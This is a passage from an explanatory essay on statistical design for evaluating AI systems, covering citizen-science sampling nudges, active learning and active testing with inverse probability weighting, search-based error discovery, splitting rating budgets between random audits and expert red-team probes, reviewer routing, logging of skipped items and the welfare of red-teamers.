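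Callaghan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evidence that behavioral nudges in citizen science projects can improve biodiversity data*, tested a similar idea on FrogID, an Australian project in which people record frogs with a phone app. According to the Australian Museum's *Choose your own adventure with FrogID*, participants in four local government areas received maps that gave each place one to five points, with more points where the project most needed records. The team updated the maps every two weeks. Over the year, people made more records in high-priority places and significantly fewer in low-priority ones. The shift was larger in the two areas with a public leaderboard, but two areas are too few to establish that the leaderboard caused this.

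The largest recent attempt took place in Canada, where most biodiversity records come from about a tenth of the land, mainly near the southern border. *Blitz the Gap* (Hébert, Earley and colleagues) describes a campaign in the summer of 2025 that gave iNaturalist users maps and lists of species to look for, organised group events and paid for some expeditions. Between June and October, iNaturalist gained its first records from 49,481 square kilometres, or 0.5% of Canada. About 60% of these square kilometres had only one observation.

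Those figures include everyone who used iNaturalist in Canada, whether or not they had heard of the campaign. Hébert and colleagues estimated its effect by comparing each user's observations per active day with their earlier rate. The 1,771 users with a link to the campaign made 1.5 times as many observations as expected, while other users made 1.15 times as many. People who joined may have been planning a busier summer anyway, so the campaign's effect could be smaller than this difference.

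Paid participants made five times as many observations as expected, but most of that gain came from a 16-person field team in British Columbia. The team's baseline was the summer of 2018, before its programme existed, so the comparison also includes seven years of growing experience. Recipients of small grants roughly doubled their output.

More observations don't necessarily fill gaps. Observations rose by 50% from the year before in places that conservationists suspect, but can't yet confirm, are important for threatened species. This is better evidence that people changed where they went, though iNaturalist was also growing. People still added many records from warm southern areas that already had plenty.

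Rewards can also change which species people report. Asia Research News' *How money or donations shape what we share about nature* describes a one-week experiment with 830 users of a Japanese nature app. Cash increased the total number of posts, while donation rewards encouraged people to share rare species. Posts about rare species are useful for discovery, but a researcher who used post counts to compare rare and common species would overestimate how common the rare ones are.

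### Complete checklists for AI raters

A rating platform could copy eBird's complete checklists fairly easily. Suppose a rater reads 50 chatbot answers and flags three. If the platform stores only the flags, the organiser can't tell this rater from someone who opened three answers and flagged them all. If it logs every answer the rater opened, and for how long, the other 47 become evidence too. At the end of a session, the platform could ask whether the rater had flagged every problem they noticed. DEF CON's organisers had part of this record, since they also knew about the conversations contestants chose not to submit.

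As on eBird, a complete log records what a rater passed over, but the rater still chooses where to look. If the organiser knows how likely raters were to open each kind of answer, inverse probability weighting can correct for that choice.

Having two people independently check the same 1,000 answers for factual errors is equivalent to making repeat visits. The organiser can then estimate how many errors both people missed, in the same way as for the bird at 400 sites. The second person has to check every answer, whatever the first one found. The estimate will probably still be too low, because both people tend to catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. Another problem is that a rater may mark an unfamiliar but correct statement as wrong.

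Ecologists have another advantage that is harder to copy. Their map is a sampling frame, a full list of the places they could sample, so Hébert and colleagues could count every square kilometre of Canada that still had no records. A chatbot operator has a similar list of last month's answers and can send raters to the neglected ones. But nobody has a list of every prompt that users might type next year or an attacker might try. Topic clusters are a partial substitute, because they come from prompts already written.

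Ecologists can also use maps to estimate conditions in places nobody has visited, since neighbouring places usually have similar temperatures and wildlife. Estimating how a model will respond to an untested prompt from its responses to similar prompts is riskier, because a small change in a request, such as the switch from English to Khmer in Singapore's red-teaming exercise, can produce a very different response.

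## Active learning: letting an algorithm choose what people label

eBird's organisers steer birdwatchers towards places with few records. Developers of machine-learning models can steer labellers in a similar way, by having an algorithm pick the items whose labels would help most. This is active learning, and it saves money when unlabelled items are plentiful and labels are expensive.

The tutorial slides *Active Learning* describe the usual loop. A developer has people label a few items picked at random from an unlabelled pool, then trains a model on those labels. The model scores the rest of the pool, people label the item with the least certain score, and the developer retrains the model. These three steps repeat until the budget runs out. Choosing the least certain items is called uncertainty sampling. If the model detects toxic comments, people would label a comment with a 51% chance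 of being toxic before one with a 99% chance.

Active learning deliberately selects an unrepresentative set of items to label. But the organiser can set and record the selection probabilities, as Chatbot Arena does when it pairs models, whereas a chatbot operator has to guess how likely users are to click.

### How a learner can miss a whole group

Plain uncertainty sampling always picks the item closest to the model's current boundary, so most items have no chance of being chosen. *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning* (Dasgupta and Hsu, 2008) gives an example in which this causes an error that further labeling never corrects. In the version below, the model's only input is the length of a chatbot's answer, and it has to find a cut-off above which answers are bad.

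| Length of answer | Share of all answers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 45% | Good |
| Short | 5% | Bad |
| Medium | 5% | Shorter half good, longer half bad |
| Long | 45% | Bad |

If people start by labeling ten random answers, there is a 60% chance that none of them is short. In that case, the model learns from very short answers that are good and long ones that are bad, and its cut-off lands among the medium answers. From then on, the model is least certain about medium answers, so people label only those, and the cut-off settles in the middle of the medium group.

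The model now gets every short answer wrong, for an error rate of 5%. A cut-off between the very short and short answers would get only half of the medium ones wrong, for an error rate of 2.5%. Extra labels don't help, because the model classifies short answers as good with high confidence, so nobody ever labels one.

Dasgupta and Hsu address this by sorting the pool into clusters of similar items before anyone labels them. People then label random items from each cluster, which gives the short answers a chance of being selected. The algorithm splits clusters whose labels are mixed and samples fewer items from those that look uniform.

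This can still waste effort. Dasgupta and Hsu describe two clusters of equal size, one with 5% of its items in the minority and the other split evenly. The algorithm takes ten times as many labels from the evenly split cluster. If the two kinds of item in that cluster can't be separated, random sampling would have done better, because more labels from the other cluster might have eliminated its errors. With chatbot answers, this could happen if one cluster consisted of jokes that people will never agree on.

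### Weighting by a recorded probability

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, replaced the fixed choice with a coin flip. For each item, their algorithm calculates a probability *p* of asking for a label and flips a coin with that probability. If it asks, the label counts as 1/*p* items. After *T* items, the estimate of a model's average error is:

estimated error = (1 / *T*) × sum of (*Q* / *p*) × loss

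Here *Q* is 1 if people labelled the item and 0 if they didn't, and the loss measures how wrong the model was about the item. This is inverse probability weighting. The estimate is right on average because each item contributes 1/*p* times its loss with probability *p*.

In a pool of 10,000 answers with the mix above, 500 are short and 500 are medium. Suppose people label all the medium answers, but each short one has only a 1 in 50 chance of being labelled, so about ten are. The poor cut-off gets those ten wrong, and the better one gets 250 medium answers wrong. If every label counted equally, the model would keep the poor cut-off. With weights, each of the ten short answers counts as 50, so the poor cut-off has 500 weighted errors against 250, and the model switches to the better one.

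Beygelzimer and colleagues keep every candidate model that has done nearly as well as the best one so far, and set *p* by comparing these models' predictions for an item. *p* is close to zero if all of them would do about equally well on the item whatever its label, and high if their predictions differ strongly. In the example, many cut-offs would fit the first ten labels but give different predictions for short answers, so people would label some short answers early on.

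The researchers prove that weighted learning eventually finds the best available model if *p* never falls below some minimum above zero. A low minimum reduces the number of labels needed but allows very large weights, which let a few ratings swing the result.

### Finding failures and measuring them

The same weights work for evaluating a finished model. Suppose software sorts 1,000 outputs into 100 doubtful ones, of which 40% are failures, and 900 that look safe, of which 2% are failures. There are then 40 + 18 = 58 failures, a true rate of 5.8%. The organiser doesn't know this rate and can collect only 100 labels.

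If people label 80 of the 100 doubtful outputs and 20 of the 900 safe ones, they will find on average 32 failures among the doubtful outputs and 0.4 among the safe ones, a raw rate of about 32%. Each doubtful label stands for 100/80 = 1.25 outputs and each safe label for 900/20 = 45, so the weighted count is 32 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 45 = 58 failures in 1,000 outputs, which restores the 5.8% rate.

That is only the average, since nobody can find 0.4 of a failure. About two times in three, the 20 safe outputs contain no failures and the estimate is around 4%. About a quarter of the time they contain one, which adds 4.5 points and makes it around 8.5%. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically misses, depends on the number of doubtful labels, *d*, and safe labels, *s*:

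standard error = √(0.1² × 0.4 × 0.6 / *d* + 0.9² × 0.02 × 0.98 / *s*)

The 0.1 and 0.9 are the two groups' shares of the outputs. The table leaves out a correction for drawing from a batch of only 1,000, which would lower the standard errors slightly.

| How people spend 100 labels | Failures found, on average | Raw failure rate | Standard error after weighting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 doubtful | 40 | 40% | No valid estimate |
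| 80 doubtful, 20 safe | 32 | 32% | 2.87 |
| 28 doubtful, 72 safe | 13 | 13% | 1.75 |
| 100 at random | 6 | 6% | 2.34 |

The 80–20 split finds more than five times as many failures as a random sample but measures the failure rate less precisely. The most precise split is 28 doubtful outputs and 72 safe ones. A random sample would need about 178 labels to match its precision. This split follows Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its outcomes. That product is 100 × 0.49 = 49 for the doubtful outputs and 900 × 0.14 = 126 for the safe ones, so the doubtful ones get 49/175, or 28%, of the labels. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies an approximate form of the rule to language models and to models that also handle images.

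To use the rule, the organiser needs a rough idea of each group's failure rate, perhaps from a small pilot. If the guess is poor, the estimate becomes noisier but stays correct on average, because the weights depend on the probabilities the organiser actually used.

Labelling only the doubtful outputs can't give a valid failure rate, even if the labels are weighted. The estimate would be 4.0%, because it would miss the 18 failures among the safe outputs. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) prove that the shortfall always equals the contribution of the items that had no chance of selection. They suggest drawing an item at random with some small probability and following the algorithm's preference the rest of the time.

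### When the correction hurts

Farquhar and colleagues also derived weights for the usual case in which an algorithm picks items one at a time and never picks the same one twice. If people label *M* items from a pool of *N*, the weight of the *m*-th label is:

weight = 1 + ((*N* − *M*) / (*N* − *m*)) × (1 / ((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*) − 1)

Here *q* is the probability that this draw would pick that item. If all the remaining items were equally likely to be picked, the weight is exactly 1. If the item was twice as likely to be picked as in that case, the weight is about a half, as long as the pool is much larger than the number of labels.

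These weights improve estimates of a model's error, and they also improved training when the researchers fitted a straight line to data that doesn't lie on one. A line can't pass close to every point, so a sample with too many unusual points pulls it away from the typical ones. Weighting brought the line close to the one the researchers would have got by labeling the whole pool.

The weights slightly worsened performance on new images for a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits. Farquhar and colleagues found that two biases had been partly cancelling out. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes its error look too low, while actively chosen examples are harder than average, which makes the error look too high. The two biases were of similar size on the digits, so using the weights to remove the second left the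 first uncorrected.

This may explain why active learning has worked for neural networks even though researchers rarely correct for the bias. Farquhar and colleagues found that only two of 15 highly cited papers on choosing training images for neural networks mentioned it. Their own experiments used small networks and few training examples, so the results are weak evidence about today's largest models.

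The argument for leaving the bias uncorrected applies only to training. Evaluation doesn't change the model, so there is no overfitting for the bias to cancel. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that weighting usually helps in evaluation and has little downside.

### Active testing

Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, developed this use of the weights. They estimate the model's likely error on each unlabelled item and draw items in proportion to that estimate. For image classifiers, they matched the precision of random sampling with about a quarter as many labels on the simpler datasets and about half as many on a harder one with 100 categories. Without the weights, the same samples clearly overstated the error.

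The method relies on good predictions of where the errors are. With perfect predictions, a single label would be enough to calculate the exact error. But in the example of the 1,000 outputs, software can only estimate that an output has a 40% or a 2% chance of failure. Drawing outputs in proportion to those chances splits the labels about 69 to 31 and gives a standard error of about 2.3 points, no better than random sampling. Neyman allocation does better here because it accounts for the uncertainty within each group.

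A model's uncertainty can be a poor guide to what people should label. Kossen and colleagues trained a standard neural network on 250 pictures of clothing and used its uncertainty to choose test images. The resulting estimates of its error were worse than those from random sampling, because the network had made some mistakes with high confidence. Those mistakes contributed most to its measured error but were unlikely to be selected.

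Using a different model to choose the images solved much of the problem. A random forest, a simpler method that combines many decision trees, worked best in that test. It didn't have to be more accurate than the network, because it made different mistakes and its predictions could differ where the network was confidently wrong. The researchers also gave every image a minimum chance of selection to limit the weights.

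Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation the method needs enough to make it practical for language models. They gave the model that chooses the items a small number of labelled examples in its prompt and then left it unchanged, rather than retraining it after every label. They tested the method on tasks with fixed answers, such as deciding whether a film review was positive or whether a sentence contained hate speech.

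The median reduction in squared error compared with random sampling was 32%. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels in a random sample, so random sampling would need nearly one and a half times as many labels to match this. A model with 7 billion parameters could choose items for testing a model ten times its size, and the method worked well even without first running the larger model on the whole pool. On a harder set of multiple-choice questions, the method still usually beat random sampling, but weaker models became less useful for choosing the items.

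Active testing failed in one case, when a 70-billion-parameter model chose film reviews for testing a model of the same size. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model's error was largest, 75% had the wrong reference label. Removing the reviews with the largest errors solved the problem. Active testing selects for apparent errors, and some of these are mistakes by the people who supplied the labels. An organiser who uses it to test a chatbot should therefore have more than one person check the surprising verdicts.

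### Checking an AI grader's work

Developers can also have one AI model grade another's outputs, which is cheap but introduces the grader's own mistakes. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a model's predictions both to choose what people label and to fill in the rest. People mostly label the items with uncertain predictions, and their labels correct the overall estimate:

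estimate = average prediction + average of (*Q* / *p*) × (human label − prediction)

Suppose an AI grader marks 60 of the 1,000 outputs as failures. People check 30 of these and find that 11 are fine. They also check 47 of the other 940, or one in 20, and find one failure that the grader missed. Each false alarm represents two and the missed failure represents 20, so the estimate is 60 − 22 + 20 = 58 failures, or 5.8%. The estimate is right on average even if the grader is biased, because every output had a known chance of being checked. But finding one more or one fewer missed failure would move the estimate by two percentage points.

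Zrnic and Candès tested the method on opinion polls, census data and protein research, and reported the same accuracy with far fewer labels than methods that don't adapt which items people label. The savings depend on how well the uncertainty scores match the model's real errors. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor scores can produce noisy estimates and wide intervals, and offers a more cautious version of the method. In *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, Ma and Candès (2026) also found the original method fragile when scores are noisy. Their method learns from the data how to turn the scores into selection probabilities.

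Other recent work also considers the cost of each rating. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) combines a cheap automated rater with an expensive one, such as a person, and uses the expensive rater only when the rating is worth its cost. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) allows for several automated predictors that differ in price and accuracy, and chooses a suitable set for each item.

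Organisers who watch the results come in may also stop when they like them, which makes an ordinary confidence interval unreliable. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method whose intervals remain valid no matter when the organiser stops.

### Asking people to search

All these methods choose from a pool of existing items, which becomes a problem when the important ones are rare. In *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, Attenberg and Provost (2009) worked on software that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech, pornography and other objectionable content. Between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million pages had such content, depending on the category. Even at one in 1,000, people would have to label about 30,000 random pages to find 30 examples.

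Uncertainty sampling doesn't solve this, because a model trained without examples of one kind of hate speech may classify it as harmless with high confidence. Attenberg and Provost therefore proposed guided learning, in which people use a search engine and their own knowledge to look for examples. They compared the approaches on six collections of text by measuring how well the resulting models ranked rare items above common ones.

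With the same number of examples, guided learning generally did much better than uncertainty sampling, which usually beat random sampling. In one collection, the researchers removed rare pages until they made up only about one in 10,000 pages. Neither random nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find even one rare page there in 10,000 attempts.

Finding a page can cost more than labelling one. On a collection of newsgroup posts, guided learning and uncertainty sampling gave equal value for money when a search cost about eight times as much as a label. In the researchers' experience, paying online workers to find several hundred rare pages cost only about twice as much per page as labelling. Where the two methods were about equally good, the best approach was to search until the gains slowed and then switch to uncertainty sampling.

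Attenberg and Provost simulated people's searches in these experiments by drawing at random from pages that already had labels, half of them from the rare category. Real people look for the examples that occur to them, and search engines favour some pages over others. The researchers acknowledge that this difference could make their results too optimistic, though searchers might also find unusually informative examples. The absence of harmful code from Anthropic's red-teaming data suggests the concern is reasonable.

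*Tradeoffs in Sampling and Search for Early Stage Interactive Text Classification*, another simulation study, found that adding text search at the start helped most when the items of interest were rare. It also found that improving a classifier quickly conflicts with getting an unbiased estimate of its performance, much as finding failures among the 1,000 outputs conflicts with measuring them.

### Beat the Machine

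In *Beat the Machine*, first presented in 2011, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost had people search for a model's mistakes. They were especially interested in "unknown unknowns", cases in which a model is confident but wrong. In their example, hate speech makes up 0.1% of web pages and a classifier gets 5% of pages of each kind wrong. Someone checking pages at random would have to go through about 20,000, including about 1,000 false alarms, to find one page of hate speech that the classifier had missed.

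The researchers instead paid workers on Mechanical Turk to submit the addresses of pages that the classifier would get wrong. They had to change the rules several times:

- At first, workers waited up to several hours for other people to judge their pages. The researchers added an instant verdict from the classifier so that workers could see whether they were on the right track.
- Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find, and some cheated. The researchers split the job in two, with a separate task for offensive pages that the classifier had passed as harmless.
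- Finally, they made the bonus depend on the classifier's confidence. A mistake made with nearly full confidence earned up to 50 cents, while a less confident one earned less. The basic pay was one cent for five pages.

Students in the comparison group checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each range of the classifier's confidence scores. Checking such a sample usually turns up more errors than a plain random sample would, because it includes more pages the classifier is unsure about.

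| Classifier | Errors among pages in the random sample | Errors among pages that workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | More than 25% |

About a quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence. Most of the errors in the random sample were pages the classifier had been unsure about.

The percentages overstate the workers' efficiency. Workers saw how the classifier had labeled a page before deciding whether to submit it, so they could discard pages it had labeled correctly. The 27% leaves out those discarded pages and the time spent finding them, whereas the students' 9% counts every page they checked. Like a red team's success rate, the workers' figures also don't measure how often either classifier fails in use. The high share of confident mistakes is better evidence for the method, because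 the random sample rarely turned up such mistakes.

A new model trained on some of the pages the workers had found could classify the rest fairly well, which suggests that the workers had uncovered whole areas the original classifier had missed. But this new model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the workers' pages. An organiser who used only one method would therefore have missed many of the errors the other found.

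Later researchers had an algorithm help decide where people search. The method in *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* summarises a model's confident predictions as simple rules, then shows workers a rule and asks them to find exceptions. An organiser can assign these rules at random and count how many people have tested each one, while workers can still use what they know to look for exceptions.

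Ipeirotis has also asked specialists for cases that are not in any existing pool of data. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, he described a system for detecting misconduct at financial institutions. Its data already included past cases, so his team asked independent financial analysts to think of kinds of misconduct that nobody had yet caught.

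## Dividing a rating budget between chosen and assigned outputs

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost had workers hunt for a classifier's mistakes and had students check a random sample. The two groups found different kinds of error, so an organiser who wants both kinds has to split the budget between the two methods. The best split depends on how biased the chosen ratings are, how often raters make mistakes and how rare the important failures are.

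### Bias, mistakes and rare failures

Suppose a chatbot fails on 20% of all requests but on 25% of the outputs raters choose to evaluate. Collecting more of these ratings doesn't remove the five-point bias, so the estimate's mean squared error can't fall below 0.05², or 0.0025. If raters instead judge *n* randomly assigned outputs without mistakes, the mean squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 / *n*, which equals 0.0025 when *n* is 64. For measuring the failure rate, 64 random ratings are therefore at least as good as any number of chosen ones.

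The number of random ratings needed to match the chosen ones depends heavily on the bias in the chosen ratings. It would be 1,600 if that bias were one point, and 16 if it were ten.

Assigned raters also make mistakes. A rater's sensitivity is the share of real failures they catch, and their specificity is the share of good outputs they correctly pass. Together these determine the failure rate that the organiser measures:

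measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

| True failure rate | Measured by ordinary raters (70% sensitivity, 95% specificity) | Measured by experts (90% sensitivity, 99% specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| 2% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| 0.2% | 5.1% | 1.2% |

Ordinary raters estimate the rate of the common failure almost as well as experts because their misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. When the true rate is 2%, false alarms far outnumber misses. In 1,000 outputs, ordinary raters catch 14 of the 20 failures but also flag 49 of the 980 good outputs. Expertise therefore matters most for rare failures, mainly because experts raise fewer false alarms. Raising only the ordinary raters' specificity to 99% would bring the measured rate to 2.4%, while raising only their sensitivity to 90% would bring it to 6.7%.

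An organiser who knows both error rates, perhaps from outputs with known answers, can calculate the true 2% from the measured 6.3%. But a small error in those rates can distort the result. If the raters' specificity is really 94% and the organiser assumes 95%, the corrected rate is 3.5%. It may be safer to have experts recheck the 63 flagged outputs and a random sample of the other 937, which include the six failures that the ordinary raters missed.

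Random sampling is a poor way to discover a very rare failure. If one output in 5,000 has the failure, 1,000 random ratings have an 18% chance of including at least one case (1 − (4,999/5,000)^1,000). If experts know roughly where to look and each of their probes has a 1-in-50 chance of finding the failure, 100 probes have an 87% chance of finding it at least once (1 − 0.98^100). Matching that chance would take about 10,000 random ratings.

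The 87% figure depends on the probes being independent. Suppose the experts all share one hunch, which has an even chance of being wrong. If it's wrong, they never find the failure, and if it's right, each probe succeeds one time in 25. A probe still succeeds one time in 50 on average, but the chance that 100 of them find the failure drops to 49%. Recruiting experts who think differently, or assigning them different areas to search, is therefore worthwhile.

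### Splitting one budget

Suppose the budget covers 1,000 ratings, an expert probe uses as much of it as five ratings, and nobody makes mistakes. The organiser wants to measure the overall failure rate, which is 20%, and to find the 1-in-5,000 failure. The table includes the small chance that the random ratings also find the rare failure.

| Random ratings | Expert probes | 95% margin of error on the failure rate | Chance of finding the rare failure |
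|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | No estimate | 98% |
| 200 | 160 | ±5.5 points | 96% |
| 500 | 100 | ±3.5 points | 88% |
| 800 | 40 | ±2.8 points | 62% |
| 1,000 | 0 | ±2.5 points | 18% |

Probes and random ratings both have diminishing returns, so splitting the budget between them is nearly always better than spending it all on one. Moving the first fifth of the budget from probes to random ratings lowers the chance of discovery by two percentage points and provides a usable estimate. Moving the last fifth narrows the margin of error by only 0.3 points and reduces the chance of discovery from 62% to 18%.

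The success rate of the probes is a guess until someone has tried a few. One probe uses as much of the budget as five random ratings, which together have a 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting the failure. Probing is therefore the better way to search as long as more than one probe in 1,000 succeeds.

### Four mixed designs

When nobody has listed a new system's failures, the natural order is for evaluators to search freely and then measure what they find. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI gives outside testers open-ended instructions when it wants to learn about new risks. Testers of GPT-4o's speech mode found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI then built tests to detect this. For the image generator DALL-E 3, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more prompts based on the testers'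 prompts, and turned these into automated tests.

Such tests are easy to repeat and can show whether a known problem has come back. To measure how common the problem is, the organiser has to sample from real traffic, preferably from the relevant part of it.

Suppose raters searching for errors discover that a chatbot sometimes gives the wrong medicine dose for a child. Questions about children's doses make up 2% of traffic, and 1% of the answers to them are wrong, which is one answer in 5,000 overall. A random sample of 1,000 answers from all traffic would contain 0.2 such errors on average. A random sample of 1,000 answers about children's doses would contain about ten, enough to estimate the error rate on this topic at 1%, give or take 0.6 percentage points. The sample should consist of new answers, since the ones that led to the discovery were bound to contain the error.

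If the organiser can list the areas that matter but not the failures inside them, it makes sense to assign the areas and leave the rest to the raters. STAR did this by assigning rules and letting red-teamers choose topics. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) combined free and set tasks in a pilot of its evaluation programme. Ordinary users talked to a chatbot about any topic they liked before each of three set tasks. The set tasks were learning about a television series without spoilers, planning a meal and planning a trip. Red-teamers attacked the chatbots in the same three scenarios, each of which stood in for a broader risk. Spoilers, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

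NIST also ran a short fixed list of prompts through each application. Annotators' labels produced risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is riskier. One company's trip planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts, compared with 3.52 under red-teaming and 3.06 with ordinary users. Another company's meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts, 3.74 under red-teaming and 3.56 with ordinary users. The lists had only five prompts for trips and eight for meals, so an organiser who relied on them would have depended heavily on whoever wrote them.

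A product with a steady stream of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also needs a random audit. The volunteered ratings are useful for finding cases to investigate, but the score should come from the audit, which has to sample from all answers, including those users have already rated. If the failure rate is around 20%, auditing 200 answers a month gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Because each month's estimate is uncertain, the rate would have to change by about 8 points between two months to be distinguishable from sampling error. Reliably detecting a 2-point change would take more than 3,000 audited answers a month.

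When only some raters have the knowledge to judge an output, the organiser can draw outputs at random and then route each one to a suitable person. The sample stays representative because routing affects who rates an output, not whether it gets rated. Routing should be based on measured skill where possible, but a small share of outputs should go to raters at random. This lets the organiser find raters who are good at subjects they have not yet been given, and check whether the routing rule works.

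### How conferences match reviewers to papers

Large computer science conferences have used this kind of routing for years. Reviewers bid on submitted papers by marking which ones they would and would not like to review. Software then assigns the papers based on the bids and other information, such as how closely a paper's text resembles the reviewer's own publications.

Bids alone would leave many papers short of reviewers. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) reports that 27% of the reviewers made 90% of the bids at this leading machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS. Reviewers placed at most two positive bids on 278 of the papers, and 1,090 papers had no positive bid from any of the area chairs, the senior people who oversee the reviews. *A SUPER\* Algorithm to Optimize Paper Bidding in Peer Review* (2020) attributes the shortage of bids partly to the order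 in which reviewers see the papers, which often follows a simple rule such as the order of submission. Papers with few bids still get reviewed because the conference assigns reviewers to them.

Some conferences have added chance to the assignment to stop groups of reviewers from arranging to review one another's papers. The organisers cap the probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper, at about 50% for example. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, realised that this also makes it possible to compare assignment rules without running a new experiment. Each review gets a weight:

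weight = probability of this pairing under the new rule / probability under the rule actually used

If the old rule gave a reviewer a 50% chance of getting a paper and the new rule would make it certain, that review counts twice. If the new rule would never make the pairing, the review is not counted. When the new rule calls for a pairing that the old one never allowed, no review exists, so the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results under different assumptions about the missing reviews.

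They applied the method to a workshop with 95 papers and 35 reviewers and to one stage of the AAAI 2022 conference, with 8,450 papers and 3,145 reviewers. The workshop had given equal weight to bids and text similarity. Raising the weight on text similarity to between 75% and 90% would have significantly increased reviewers' average expertise. Above 90%, they could not draw a firm conclusion because too many of the new pairings had been impossible under the old rule.

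The researchers conclude that more weight on text similarity leads to better reviews, but their direct comparison with bids comes from the workshop's 285 assigned reviews. Some evidence from AAAI suggests that giving positive bids more weight would have slightly increased reviewers' expertise. The researchers also measured quality by reviewers' ratings of their own expertise, which may be a poor guide to whether they judged the paper correctly.

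Removing the random element would have raised average expertise only slightly, if at all, at either venue. This suggests that a system that routes by skill can keep some random allocation with little loss of expertise. Saveski and colleagues add that reviewers may be more willing to review again if they get papers they bid on. Raters might respond similarly, since the TopCoder programmers worked longer when they got the arrangement they wanted.

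### What to log

The organiser can't make these comparisons from the finished ratings alone. At a minimum, the platform should also record every output it showed, whether the rater rated, skipped or declined it, and how the rater came to see it.

| Design | What else to log | What the organiser can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Free search, then a random sample | Areas each searcher tried, time spent and failed attempts | The failure can happen, and how often it happens in the traffic sampled |
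| Assigned areas with free choice inside | The area each rater received, attempts made there, and any areas declined or swapped | Which areas people tested and how heavily, with success rates that apply only to those attempts |
| Random audit beside volunteered ratings | Which audited answers users had also rated | The failure rate across all answers, and how far the volunteered ratings are off |
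| Routing by skill with a random share | Each rater's chance of receiving each output, and every reassignment | The failure rate, if the outputs themselves are a random sample, and which routing rule works better |

Raters may skip an item for several reasons, including to protect their performance reviews. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes a data-labelling firm where annotators had to decide whether two listings were for the same product. One annotator and her colleagues could not tell whether an item was a film or a video game. A colleague advised her to skip it because low accuracy or a low hourly count would look bad in her review. Skips at such a firm would be concentrated among the ambiguous items, where a developer most needs to know what people think.

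Skip rates also depend on the design of the task. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020), annotators wrote or edited sentences and could skip any prompt they considered unusable. They skipped about 2.5% of prompts in one version of the task and about 10% in another that only worked if two given texts were both understandable and different enough from each other. A high skip rate may therefore reflect poor prompts rather than reluctant raters.

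In *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026) studied workers who sorted consumer complaints into categories and could decline to answer. Some workers answered about 75% of the time and others 97%. Overall, workers answered 97.2% of the easiest tenth of the complaints but 82.7% of the hardest tenth.

These answer rates would bias a failure rate only slightly. Suppose half of a chatbot's outputs are easy to judge, with a 5% failure rate, and half are hard, with a 50% failure rate, so the true failure rate is 27.5%. If raters judge the easy outputs at the rate they answered the easiest complaints, and the hard outputs at the rate they answered the hardest, the failure rate among the judged outputs is 25.7%. The bias would be larger if raters tended to skip the failures among the hard outputs, and researchers could not detect this from the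 log of skips alone.

A refusal can also be useful information. If people mostly decline cases near the border between two categories, a refusal suggests that the case is close to that border. In Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan's model, the information from seeing whether someone answers is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*), where *r* is the probability of an answer. This product is 0.25 when *r* is 0.5 and about 0.05 when *r* is 0.95. At the two largest budgets they tested, using this information to choose which complaints to label led to fewer errors than a method that considered only how likely an answer was. At the smallest budget, ordinary uncertainty sampling did better. The model assumes that the correct category doesn't affect whether someone answers once the text is known.

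The log should also have a separate button for "can't tell." When NIST's annotators judged whether a chatbot in the pilot had broken its rules, they said yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not determine the answer 111 times. The violation rate is 29% if the undecided cases are left out, 25% if they all count as compliant, and 40% if they all count as violations. Reporting this range adds only a line and shows readers how much the rate depends on the undecided cases.

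### The right to decline

Red-teamers have to help produce some outputs that are distressing to read. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that red-teaming differs from content moderation because red-teamers act out the part of a malicious user. They cite accounts of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, though red-teamers in Anthropic's study felt positive about the work. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that little empirical research exists on the psychological effects. It lists possible protections, including warnings, breaks, opt-outs and letting people choose topics within their own risk tolerance.

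Pendse and colleagues draw most of their advice from actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators. They suggest limiting exposure, giving people a varied mix of projects, and setting aside time to talk with colleagues. Among content moderators, talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, while using mental health services was not, perhaps partly because some moderators feared that counsellors would report back to their employer. Many red-teamers are contractors without health benefits, so they may also worry that they won't be hired again if they refuse work. An organiser who gives raters the right to decline items should still pay for those items and leave them out of performance scores.

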